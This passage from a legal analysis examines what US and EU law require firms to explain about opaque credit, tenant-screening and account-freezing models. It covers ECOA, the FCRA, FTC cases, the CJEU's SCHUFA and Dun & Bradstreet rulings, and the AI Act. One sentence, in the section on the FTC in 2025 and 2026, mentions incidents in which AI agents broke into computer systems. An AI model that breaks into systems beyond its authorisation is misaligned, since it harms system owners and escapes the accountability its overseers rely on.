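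The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*) in the federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. They challenge the end of disparate-impact liability, the narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and the new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund. The rule did not change section 1002.9, so lenders will still have to give applicants reasons whichever side wins.

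### New guidance for banks on their models

Banks also answer to supervisors for how they manage their models. For fifteen years the main US guidance on this was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, the revised guidance on validation and "effective challenge" described earlier. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

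SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once, in its advice on judging whether a model is conceptually sound. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore choose benchmarking and compare its boosted-tree model's predictions with those of an older scorecard. If the new model performed well, this would be some evidence that it was sound, but the comparison would not explain why the model gave the car-loan applicant that score.

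The model risk guidance was not written to protect credit applicants. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using a model, and it does not discuss adverse action notices. It treats complexity as a source of added risk and calls for more rigorous oversight of models that matter more to the bank. But the guidance is not enforceable, so an examiner who objects to a model that nobody understands needs other grounds. ECOA provides those grounds if the bank's notices are wrong.

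SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. Banks must decide what controls these tools need. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, including boosted trees and the neural networks that lenders use for scoring. If a bank used a large language model to read applications and recommend refusals, Regulation B would still require the bank to state the factors it actually considered, even though SR 26-2 would not apply to the model.

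### State law

The CFPB expected the states to take over some of its enforcement, and they have the legal power to do so. Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC. State attorneys general can also bring cases under the federal law that created the CFPB. In 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over its use of AI in lending. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may still be unlawful under the state's own statute.

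Colorado has gone further, with a law specifically on automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, a bank there will have to disclose clearly when it uses AI in decisions that affect customers, as Crosman reported in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). If the AI leads it to refuse a loan or a new account, the bank will have to show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as covered financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

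The right to see the data is in some respects more useful than the right to reasons under ECOA. Fischl's lender had relied on a credit report with two errors, and he would have had a good chance of spotting both if the lender had been obliged to show him everything it used. The right also covers people refused a bank account, whom ECOA does not cover. But an applicant cannot tell from a complete list of inputs which of them counted against her, and a long list may obscure the few that did. A bank with a black-box model can also provide such a list easily, because it knows what data went in even if it cannot follow what the model did with them. To find out why she was refused, a borrower in Colorado will still need the principal reasons that the bank must give her under federal law.

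## What can the FTC demand of firms whose algorithms are opaque?

The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that lie about their algorithms, that report false information about people, or that harm people with systems they never tested. It can also make lenders other than banks comply with ECOA's duty to give reasons. But that duty covers only credit. When a landlord rejects an applicant, the FTC can use the Fair Credit Reporting Act and Section 5 of the FTC Act, neither of which clearly entitles the applicant to a reason.

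### What a refused tenant learns

Suppose a man applies for an apartment and the landlord buys a report on him from a tenant-screening company. These companies often supply a score, or a recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or deny. They advertise their use of AI, but NCLC told members of Congress in August 2026 that exactly how their models work is unclear. The company gives the man a score of 540, and the landlord, who requires at least 600, refuses him.

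The landlord must send the applicant an FCRA notice, and the applicant then has 60 days to ask the screening company for his file. The notice serves its purpose if the file contains the eviction of another man with the same name, because the applicant can dispute the entry.

But suppose the file is correct, and shows two late card payments, a short rental history and an old eviction case that he won. The landlord doesn't have to say which of these counted against him, and may not know, having received only a score. The company can leave that score out of the copy of the file it gives him, because the FCRA exempts risk scores from that disclosure.

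The applicant would learn more if the landlord had used an ordinary credit score, since the notice would then have to include the score and its key factors. The FCRA defines a credit score as a score that lenders use to predict behaviour such as default, which probably excludes scores made for landlords. If the landlord had run his application through its own software, without buying a report, it would not have to send him an FCRA notice.

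The FCRA requires tenant screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. RealPage, which matched housing applicants to criminal records, paid a $3 million penalty for failing to do so. That duty covers the facts in a report, so a company with accurate records could still feed them into a formula that nobody understands or that predicts nothing. NCLC cites a CFPB finding that documented model validation, which is common in credit, did not appear to be widespread in tenant screening.

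Consumer advocates report that landlords often fail to send the FCRA notice, and many courts allow only public authorities such as the FTC to enforce the requirement.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 is much less specific. A practice is deceptive if a false claim or an omission about something that affects people's choices misleads those acting reasonably. According to the National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

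If the screening company advertised its score as validated without ever having tested it, that would be deceptive, but the person misled would be the landlord. An unfairness claim fits the tenant's position better. He did not choose the company and could not avoid it, and the harm would be substantial if its score wrongly kept many people out of homes. Only the FTC could bring either case, because individuals cannot sue under Section 5. If the FTC won, it could make the company drop the false claim or fix the score, but the tenant might still not learn why the landlord refused him.

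The FTC could in theory argue that it is unfair to refuse people without giving reasons. A company sued on this theory would have a good defense, because Congress required a notice for refused tenants in the FCRA but did not require it to give reasons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted the FTC to go further. In a consultation on possible new rules, it asked the FTC to treat automated decisions about consumers as unfair and deceptive unless the company discloses the system's logic, factors, inputs and training data in a form people can understand (EPIC, 2022). No rule had followed by the time Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, left in early 2025.

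### Frozen bank accounts

Bank customers can be worse off than tenants. Banks use machine learning to flag suspicious payments and sometimes freeze or close an account in response to an alert. NCLC reports that complaints to the CFPB about account closures have more than doubled since 2017. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to over a million people for improperly freezing or closing accounts, largely because of an automated fraud detection system.

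When a bank acts on its own monitoring, it has not used a consumer report, so the FCRA does not require a notice, and ECOA does not apply to deposits. The FTC cannot use Section 5 to require a notice either, because the FTC Act exempts banks and leaves their oversight to the CFPB and the banking agencies.

Complex models are only part of the reason banks don't explain account freezes. Banks must report certain suspicious transactions to the government and may not reveal that they have done so, and many conclude that they cannot explain a freeze at all. NCLC argues that the law forbids disclosing the report but not the activity that raised concern. That seems right, but telling a customer which transfers looked like money laundering comes close to revealing the report, so banks understandably want a regulator to confirm NCLC's reading first.

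NCLC has asked for such guidance. It also proposes treating a blocked electronic withdrawal as an "error" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which would require the bank to investigate by a deadline and tell the customer what it found. Mistakes are common enough to justify such a procedure. In one sample of the largest US banks, staff reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, so most alerts did not lead to a report.

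### What the FTC told firms from 2020 to 2024

The FTC made its most direct statement about explanation two years before the CFPB's first circular, in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (Smith, 2020), a blog post by Andrew Smith, then director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection. Smith told companies that if they deny people something of value because of an algorithm, they should "explain why". He answered the objection that an algorithm has too many factors to explain by pointing out that lenders already have to give specific reasons, so they must know what data their model uses and how the data leads to a decision.

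That is a good answer for lenders. Smith told them what they "must" do, but he advised other companies only to "consider" how they would explain a decision if a customer asked. In his example of a landlord who refuses a tenant because of an AI-generated score, he said that the landlord must send an FCRA notice but did not say that the landlord must give reasons.

The post also recalled the FTC's case against CompuCredit, the card company that cut customers' credit limits for using certain businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived customers by never telling them that such purchases could reduce their credit. The case is probably the closest the FTC has come to penalising a missing explanation under Section 5. But CompuCredit knew which purchases it penalised, so the case offers little guidance on how the FTC would treat a company that does not know what its algorithm penalises.

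A second post, by the FTC attorney Elisa Jillson in April 2021, was mostly about bias, according to Jercich's *'Hold yourself accountable' on keeping AI unbiased*. EPIC (2021) reported that the post's headings included "Embrace transparency and independence" and "Do more good than harm". The second heading is a loose version of the unfairness test, and the National Law Review called it a very broad interpretation of the law that could lead to a wide range of enforcement. The advice on transparency added no duty to explain individual decisions.

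In April 2023 Khan and officials from other agencies warned AI companies that existing law applied to them. She said the FTC would "not hesitate to crack down", according to Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about unfair AI practices* (2023). The agencies issued a joint statement, and a larger group, including the Department of Justice and the FTC, published a new version a year later. The 2024 version lists "Model Opacity and Access" as one of three possible sources of discrimination, along with bad data and poor design. The agencies reasoned that when a system is a black box, developers, businesses and the public find it harder to know whether it is fair. They did not call opacity itself a violation or claim new powers over it.

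The FTC has since removed some of this guidance. In March 2025 it deleted more than 300 posts, most of them from Khan's time, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Those deletions covered four years of business guidance, a period that includes Jillson's post but not Smith's, which dates from President Trump's first term. Later that year the FTC removed other posts without explanation, including one on AI and the risk of consumer harm, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*.

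The legal effect is small because a blog post is not binding and the joint statement only described powers that the agencies already had. The statement has also lost some of its substance, since two of its main examples were circulars that the CFPB has withdrawn. What Smith wrote about lenders still holds because it rests on ECOA.

### Rite Aid

The FTC's leading case about a company that did not understand its own system is its December 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of having shoplifted or caused other trouble. With two contractors, it built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality ones from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a customer's face to the database, it alerted staff.

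According to the FTC, thousands of the alerts were wrong. The system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country and matched customers to people Rite Aid had added to the database thousands of miles away. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police, sometimes in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it.

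The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition unfairly and had broken a 2010 order on data security, as Mayer Brown explains in *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). Rite Aid settled but disagreed with the facial-recognition allegations, according to Zboraj in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory of unfairness.

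The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy, asked its vendors whether they had, or kept track of false matches afterwards. Rite Aid could have done all of this with a black-box model, because measuring an error rate only requires comparing the alerts with who the customers really were. Even if Rite Aid had found very few errors, it could not have explained why the software matched a particular face, but nothing in the FTC's allegations suggests that this alone would have been unlawful.

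The settlement has the same emphasis. It bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company uses other automated biometric systems, it must:

- tell people when it enters them in a database and when it acts against them because of the system's output
- investigate complaints and answer them in writing
- stop using a system if it cannot control the risks to consumers

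A wrongly accused customer would at least learn that a machine had flagged her, and she could demand an answer. The last condition resembles the CFPB's 2022 position that a lender may not use a model it cannot explain, but it depends on whether the company can control the harm, and it binds only Rite Aid.

Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. The FTC has made other firms destroy algorithms too, and it said in the 2024 joint statement that this was because they were trained on data the firms should not have collected. The reasoning is that a company should not benefit from data it had no right to, and it would still benefit if it deleted the data but kept the model. None of this applies to a lender or landlord that lawfully collected its data and then built a model it can't explain.

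### The FTC in 2025 and 2026

Mufarrige, Smith's successor under the present Commission, takes a narrower view. He said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that a lack of transparency is a consumer protection problem "only when a misrepresentation or failure to disclose misleads consumers". Drivers need to know the full price of a car, in his view, but not how the engine works. He was speaking for himself and about prices, but the same principle would apply to algorithms.

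The comparison with a car suits the buyer of an AI product better than a rental applicant who was turned down. A driver can judge a car by driving it and buy another if it disappoints. The applicant did not choose the screening model, sees only its result, and needs to know how the model reached that result to challenge it.

The Commission's recent AI cases follow Mufarrige's principle. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate, but the FTC alleged that in the company's own tests on non-academic writing it was right only 53.2% of the time. The charge was about the accuracy claim, so a company that sold an equally opaque tool but described its accuracy honestly would not have faced it. In December 2025 the Commission set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews. Mufarrige said the law does not allow the FTC to condemn a technology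 merely because someone might misuse it.

In July 2026 the FTC invited comments on a draft policy about AI accuracy. The agency is concerned that companies could deceive users who expect objective answers by secretly steering their models towards ideological goals. The draft follows from an executive order by President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that a company could avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims.

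The FTC's proposed policy statement is about hidden aims, so it poses less risk to a developer that does not know why its model makes mistakes. The FTC attributes "hallucinations", or false statements that a model makes up, to the limits of technology and resources, and says they do not by themselves raise a Section 5 concern, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

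The draft also says that federal law overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict, on the theory that fear of liability for disparate impact could push companies to make their models less accurate. That theory does not obviously apply to the duties in Colorado's revised law to show people the data behind a refusal and let them correct it, because a bank can do both without changing its model's output.

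By September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was stressing that companies are responsible for what their AI does. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he objected to language that treats agents as people, because it helps companies avoid blame, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, thinks companies will in effect need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied.

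Ferguson's refusal to let a company blame its tools is close to the CFPB's old position on complex models. But if a landlord's AI agent rejected the tenant, the logs could show who had set the agent to work, what it was allowed to do and when it rejected him, without showing what in his record led to the rejection.

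## How much must a firm explain under EU law?

Under EU law, a firm that uses a fully automated process to refuse someone must explain, if they ask, how it used their personal data to reach that result. The person must be able to understand the explanation, and the firm cannot withhold it because its model is complex. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled this in February 2025, in the Austrian phone contract case.

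The duty comes from the GDPR and, unlike the US duty to give reasons, is not limited to credit. A rental applicant could rely on it if a landlord's system rejected him automatically. It does not clearly apply if a person played a real part in the decision, but two newer laws, one on consumer credit and the AI Act, cover those cases too. The consumer credit law took effect on 20 November 2026, while the EU has agreed to postpone most of the relevant parts of the AI Act.

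### The two GDPR articles

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges read this as a prohibition in principle, which a firm can break even if nobody complains. A firm may take automated decisions only if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights
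- she has explicitly consented

A bank that decides on car loans by computer would usually rely on the contract or the applicant's consent to justify doing so. It must then let the applicant have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

Article 15, the right of access, lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require it to give the same kind of information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data.

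### The dispute over a right to explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but neither article contains the word "explanation". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that introduce the law. They help courts interpret it but do not create rights themselves, so scholars disagreed for years about what a refused applicant could demand.

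Goodman and Flaxman (2016) began the dispute by claiming, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, that the GDPR would effectively create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an account of how a system works in general, which a bank can write before it has any applicants, from an account of why the bank refused a particular applicant. In their view, the GDPR required only the general account. They noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. They also noted that Article 15 repeats the phrase used in Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is any decision to explain.

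On this reading, a bank could give the car-loan applicant the same general list of factors that it gives everyone, and stop there.

Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the person who receives it contest the decision. They also thought the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision was overstated. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a full account of the model, together with the applicant's record, explains the applicant's result.

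Wachter and colleagues had the better argument on the drafting history. Their comparison with Articles 13 and 14 was weaker, because people can use Article 15 at any time, including after a refusal. The argument about full accounts of a model is logically correct but of little practical help to an applicant faced with hundreds of decision trees.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) thought that a right to explanation would do little good even if it existed, because most people lack the time and expertise to use it. Courts cannot resolve that objection by ruling on what the GDPR means.

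### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. A lender had turned down a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the items it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

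If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one. The lender might, but could not provide it, because agencies do not generally tell lenders how they calculate scores.

The CJEU closed this gap by interpreting "decision" broadly. The referring German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that, on those facts, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

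A credit agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore give the people it scores an explanation, and it may score them only if one of the three exceptions applies. German law had rules on using credit scores, but the referring court seriously doubted that those rules authorised agencies to produce them.

The ruling deals with the complaint that a firm cannot explain a model because someone else built it, but only where an agency scores people itself. If a bank buys a model from a software company and runs it on its own applicants, the bank normally controls the data and owes the explanation. Before buying, it should make sure that the vendor will tell it enough to give one.

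The test depends on how lenders use scores, which applicants cannot see. If a bank often lends to people with low scores and turns down others with high ones, the score might be only one influence among several, and the agency would then have to explain much less. The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score for the score to count as a decision.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the case as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

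D&B had explained little to her. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had refused her because her credit was bad. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that D&B had broken Article 15, and the decision became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, turned down her request to do so because it thought D&B had done enough, even though D&B had given her no new information since the ruling.

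CK challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which then had to work out exactly what D&B must disclose. It appointed an expert, who listed:

- the data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

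The expert also wanted CK to be able to check D&B's answer, so D&B would have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", and whether such information includes the inputs, the parameters, their influence on the score and the reason for CK's particular rating. It asked whether CK must receive enough information to contest the decision effectively and to tell whether D&B's account was true. It also asked what to do if checking that account would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could refuse access as a rule in such cases.

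### What the firm has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU began by comparing the wording of Article 15 in several languages. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version and to "relevant" in the Romanian, and the court decided that these senses complement each other. The Czech and Polish versions refer to the "procedure" and "principles" of a decision instead of its "logic", and the court adopted both terms.

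The court also considered the purpose of the right. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest an automated decision under Article 22 unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The firm must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data.

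This largely settled the scholarly dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. A general description written before CK applied would not explain her result. The phrase "actually applied" also rules out a plausible account of a method the firm did not use. The court said that if D&B had used one method to refuse her and another to produce the favourable score it sent her, it would have to explain how the results came to differ.

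A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, nor is a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK was therefore not entitled to everything on the expert's list merely because an expert would need it to check the score.

As a simpler option, the court said the Vienna judges could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter had proposed this kind of explanation with Mittelstadt and Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017).

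For example, the car-loan applicant's scorecard total was −0.9, a 29% chance of default, and the bank lends only below 20%. Without the recent missed payment, her total would have been −1.6, or 17%. If she had used so little of her credit limit that utilisation added nothing, her total would have been −1.8, or 14%. The bank could tell her that either change would have got her the loan.

Explanations of this kind avoid a difficulty that lenders face under US law. In the boosted-tree version of the example, the bank could not say whether high utilisation or the missed payment mattered more. But it can tell her that removing either one would have cut her risk to about 9%.

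A bank can also find this out by rerunning the model on an altered record, even if nobody there understands how it works, so the court's suggestion is attractive to firms with black-box models. But a few altered results show only how the model responds near one person's record. They may not amount to the "procedure and principles" behind the decision, and the court did not say how much more a firm should add. It also made the suggestion as a remark to another court about one kind of profiling, and did not rule that such statements are always enough.

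If CK's sex or address had changed the result, D&B would have had to tell her that the result would have been different for a man or for someone living in another district. She could have used that explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory, though not to improve her record.

EU law requires a fuller explanation than Regulation B does. A US lender need only name the factor that counted against an applicant, but under Article 15 of the GDPR the firm must also give her some idea of how it used the data. But a US lender must send or offer its reasons without being asked, while under the GDPR alone the applicant generally has to ask.

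### Complexity as an excuse

The CJEU held, in half a sentence, that the complexity of the operations cannot relieve a firm of its duty to explain. It did not give separate reasons for this, but they can be found in the rest of the judgment. The explanation is meant to let a person contest a decision, and she needs the explanation at least as much when the decision came from a complicated model.

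The court's other requirements create more work for a bank the more complicated its model is. A small scorecard needs almost no further explanation. With a boosted-tree model, the bank cannot send the applicant the trees or describe them one by one. It has to find out what mattered in her case, check that this is correct, and explain it briefly.

This is close to the CFPB's 2022 position, but the CJEU did not add, as the CFPB did, that a firm may not use a model it cannot explain. In practice the difference may be small. A firm that cannot explain its automated decisions breaks Article 15 each time someone asks for an explanation, and data protection authorities can fine it or order it to stop the processing. The authorities in Berlin and Hamburg have fined firms over unexplained decisions.

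In the two cases, SCHUFA and D&B knew how they calculated their scores and wanted to keep their methods secret. The sentence on complexity is broad enough to cover a firm that does not understand its own model, but no judge has yet had to decide what such a firm must do when its best explanation is only an approximation.

### How a court handles a trade secret

A formula is not an adequate explanation, so a firm can often satisfy the applicant without revealing its formula. The conflict arises when someone wants to check whether the explanation is true. D&B had given CK information that seemed to contradict the refusal, and only someone who could see the actual calculation could find out why.

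The CJEU held that a firm cannot decide for itself that secrecy comes first. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The firm claims that the information it would have to give contains trade secrets or other people's personal data.
2. It must hand that information to the data protection authority or the court.
3. The authority or court weighs the applicant's rights against those of the firm and anyone else affected.
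4. It decides how much the applicant may see, which may be all of it or only a part.

Under the GDPR, firms should respect trade secrets but should not withhold all information because of them. Where possible, they should give access in a way that does not infringe other people's rights.

Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a law, because authorities and courts must balance the competing interests case by case and a state cannot fix the result in advance.

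This is a sensible way to treat secrecy. The authority can compare the explanation with the real formula, and its staff must keep what they learn confidential, so the firm's competitors gain nothing. The approach also works for the expert's list of other people's scores, which CK could not have received without intruding on those people's privacy.

But the authority needs staff who can understand the model, and the procedure is slow. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after an Austrian court found that D&B had not properly informed CK. The case, which began over a contract that would have cost her €120 a year, then went back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long, so Edwards and Veale's doubts about individual rights are still partly justified.

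### The effect of a human signature

A firm can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. If a loan officer studies the car-loan applicant's file, treats the score as one piece of evidence and sometimes disagrees with it, the decision is not based solely on automated processing. The applicant can still obtain her data, including any score the bank has stored. But her right to an explanation is uncertain, because Article 15 requires firms to give information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions, without specifying when else they must give it.

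An officer who merely signs what the computer recommends does not have this effect. In guidelines that the CJEU cited in CK's case, the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. Under the SCHUFA ruling, if the score comes from an outside agency and the bank's officers nearly always follow it, the score itself can count as an automated decision, regardless of any review at the bank.

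Many cases between these are uncertain. A bank might give its officers full authority but only two minutes per file, or its officers might overturn one refusal in fifty. The evidence of such practices is in the bank's records, and an applicant who receives a letter with an officer's name on it has little reason to ask for it.

A black-box model makes such a review less credible, because an officer who cannot tell why an applicant's score is low has little basis for disagreeing with it. If a bank says that its model is too complex to explain but that its officers genuinely review the results, it needs to show what they are reviewing.

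### What newer law adds

The EU has since passed two laws that let people demand an explanation even if a human took part in the decision. The table compares them with the GDPR.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions in any field | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | Significant decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, including credit scoring |
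| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data and takes the decision, which may be a scoring agency | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, but in practice probably 2 December 2027 |

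Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, is the most important law for the car-loan applicant at present. It generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Each member state has to pass laws to implement it, and lenders have had to follow those laws since 20 November 2026.

Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for human intervention if the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involved automated processing of her data. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 18 does not say the processing must be "solely" automated, so a bank whose officer studied the file and agreed with the model owes her an explanation just as a fully automated lender does.

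Article 18 also makes the right easier to use. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and tell her how to get a human assessment and contest the decision. Unlike many US lenders, it still does not have to put its reasons in the refusal letter, so the consumer has to ask for them.

The lender must explain the logic even if it bought the score from an agency such as SCHUFA. The directive does not exempt a lender that lacks the information, so lenders will need contracts that require agencies to supply it. The borrower can also ask the agency for an explanation under the GDPR if the lender relied heavily on the score. CK would have had only this GDPR right, because the directive's definition of credit excludes continuing services that customers pay for as they go, such as an ordinary phone subscription.

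### The AI Act and its start date

Annex III of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists the uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation if a deployer uses such a system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

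Article 86 covers hiring, education and public benefits as well as credit. Like the directive, it applies even if the decision is not fully automated. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will continue to govern most fully automated refusals.

It is unclear how much detail an explanation of the "main elements of the decision" must include. A bank might say that its AI system gave an applicant a score below the cut-off and that an officer confirmed the refusal. This describes the system's role but does not tell the applicant what in her record led to the refusal. A recital says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. If courts read Article 86 as the CJEU read the GDPR, the bank's answer will not be enough.

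The duty falls on the deployer, who may know little about the model. The Act tries to help by placing duties on the developer too. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Their instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. These duties run from developer to deployer, and an applicant cannot use Article 13 to demand an explanation from the developer. (The Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models are separate.)

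The wording may also reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in SCHUFA's case. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under its own authority. A phone operator that buys only a score from an agency could argue that the agency is the one using the system. The agency could answer that it did not make the decision. The text allows this outcome, though a court would probably try to avoid it, as the CJEU did in 2023.

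The Act as passed would have applied the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. EU institutions provisionally agreed to change this on 7 May 2026 through the AI package, one of two packages of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, according to the law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The main high-risk obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The institutions delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

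Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those obligations, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A firm would reply that the right exists only for high-risk systems, and that the European Commission's proposed delay included the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The firm's argument seems stronger. Until a court decides, applicants are safer relying on the GDPR or, for consumer loans, on the directive.

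### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The other Digital Omnibus package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR but not the Consumer Credit Directive. It is not yet law.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission wanted to reword it to say that firms may take such decisions only in those three cases. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording would change the emphasis, but it would still forbid automated decisions in all other cases.

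More importantly, the Commission proposed changing the contract exception. Today a bank can rely on it only if an automated decision is "necessary", and a critic can argue that it is not, because an employee could have assessed the application. Under the proposal, that possibility would not count against the bank. More lenders could then automate their refusals without asking for consent.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, soon pulled back from part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions. However, according to a recital in that draft, a firm may still automate a decision that a human could have taken. If several automated methods work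 equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive one. That could favour a model that needs less personal data, but it is doubtful that it would favour one that is easier to explain.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It can negotiate a final text with the European Parliament only after Parliament settles its own position, which is due in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

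Two other parts of the package could affect explanations more than the new wording of Article 22. The Commission wanted to clarify that data about a person is not "personal data" for a firm with no realistic means of identifying her. A scoring company that received only coded records might then have argued that it held no personal data and owed nobody an explanation. The Council decided to keep the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

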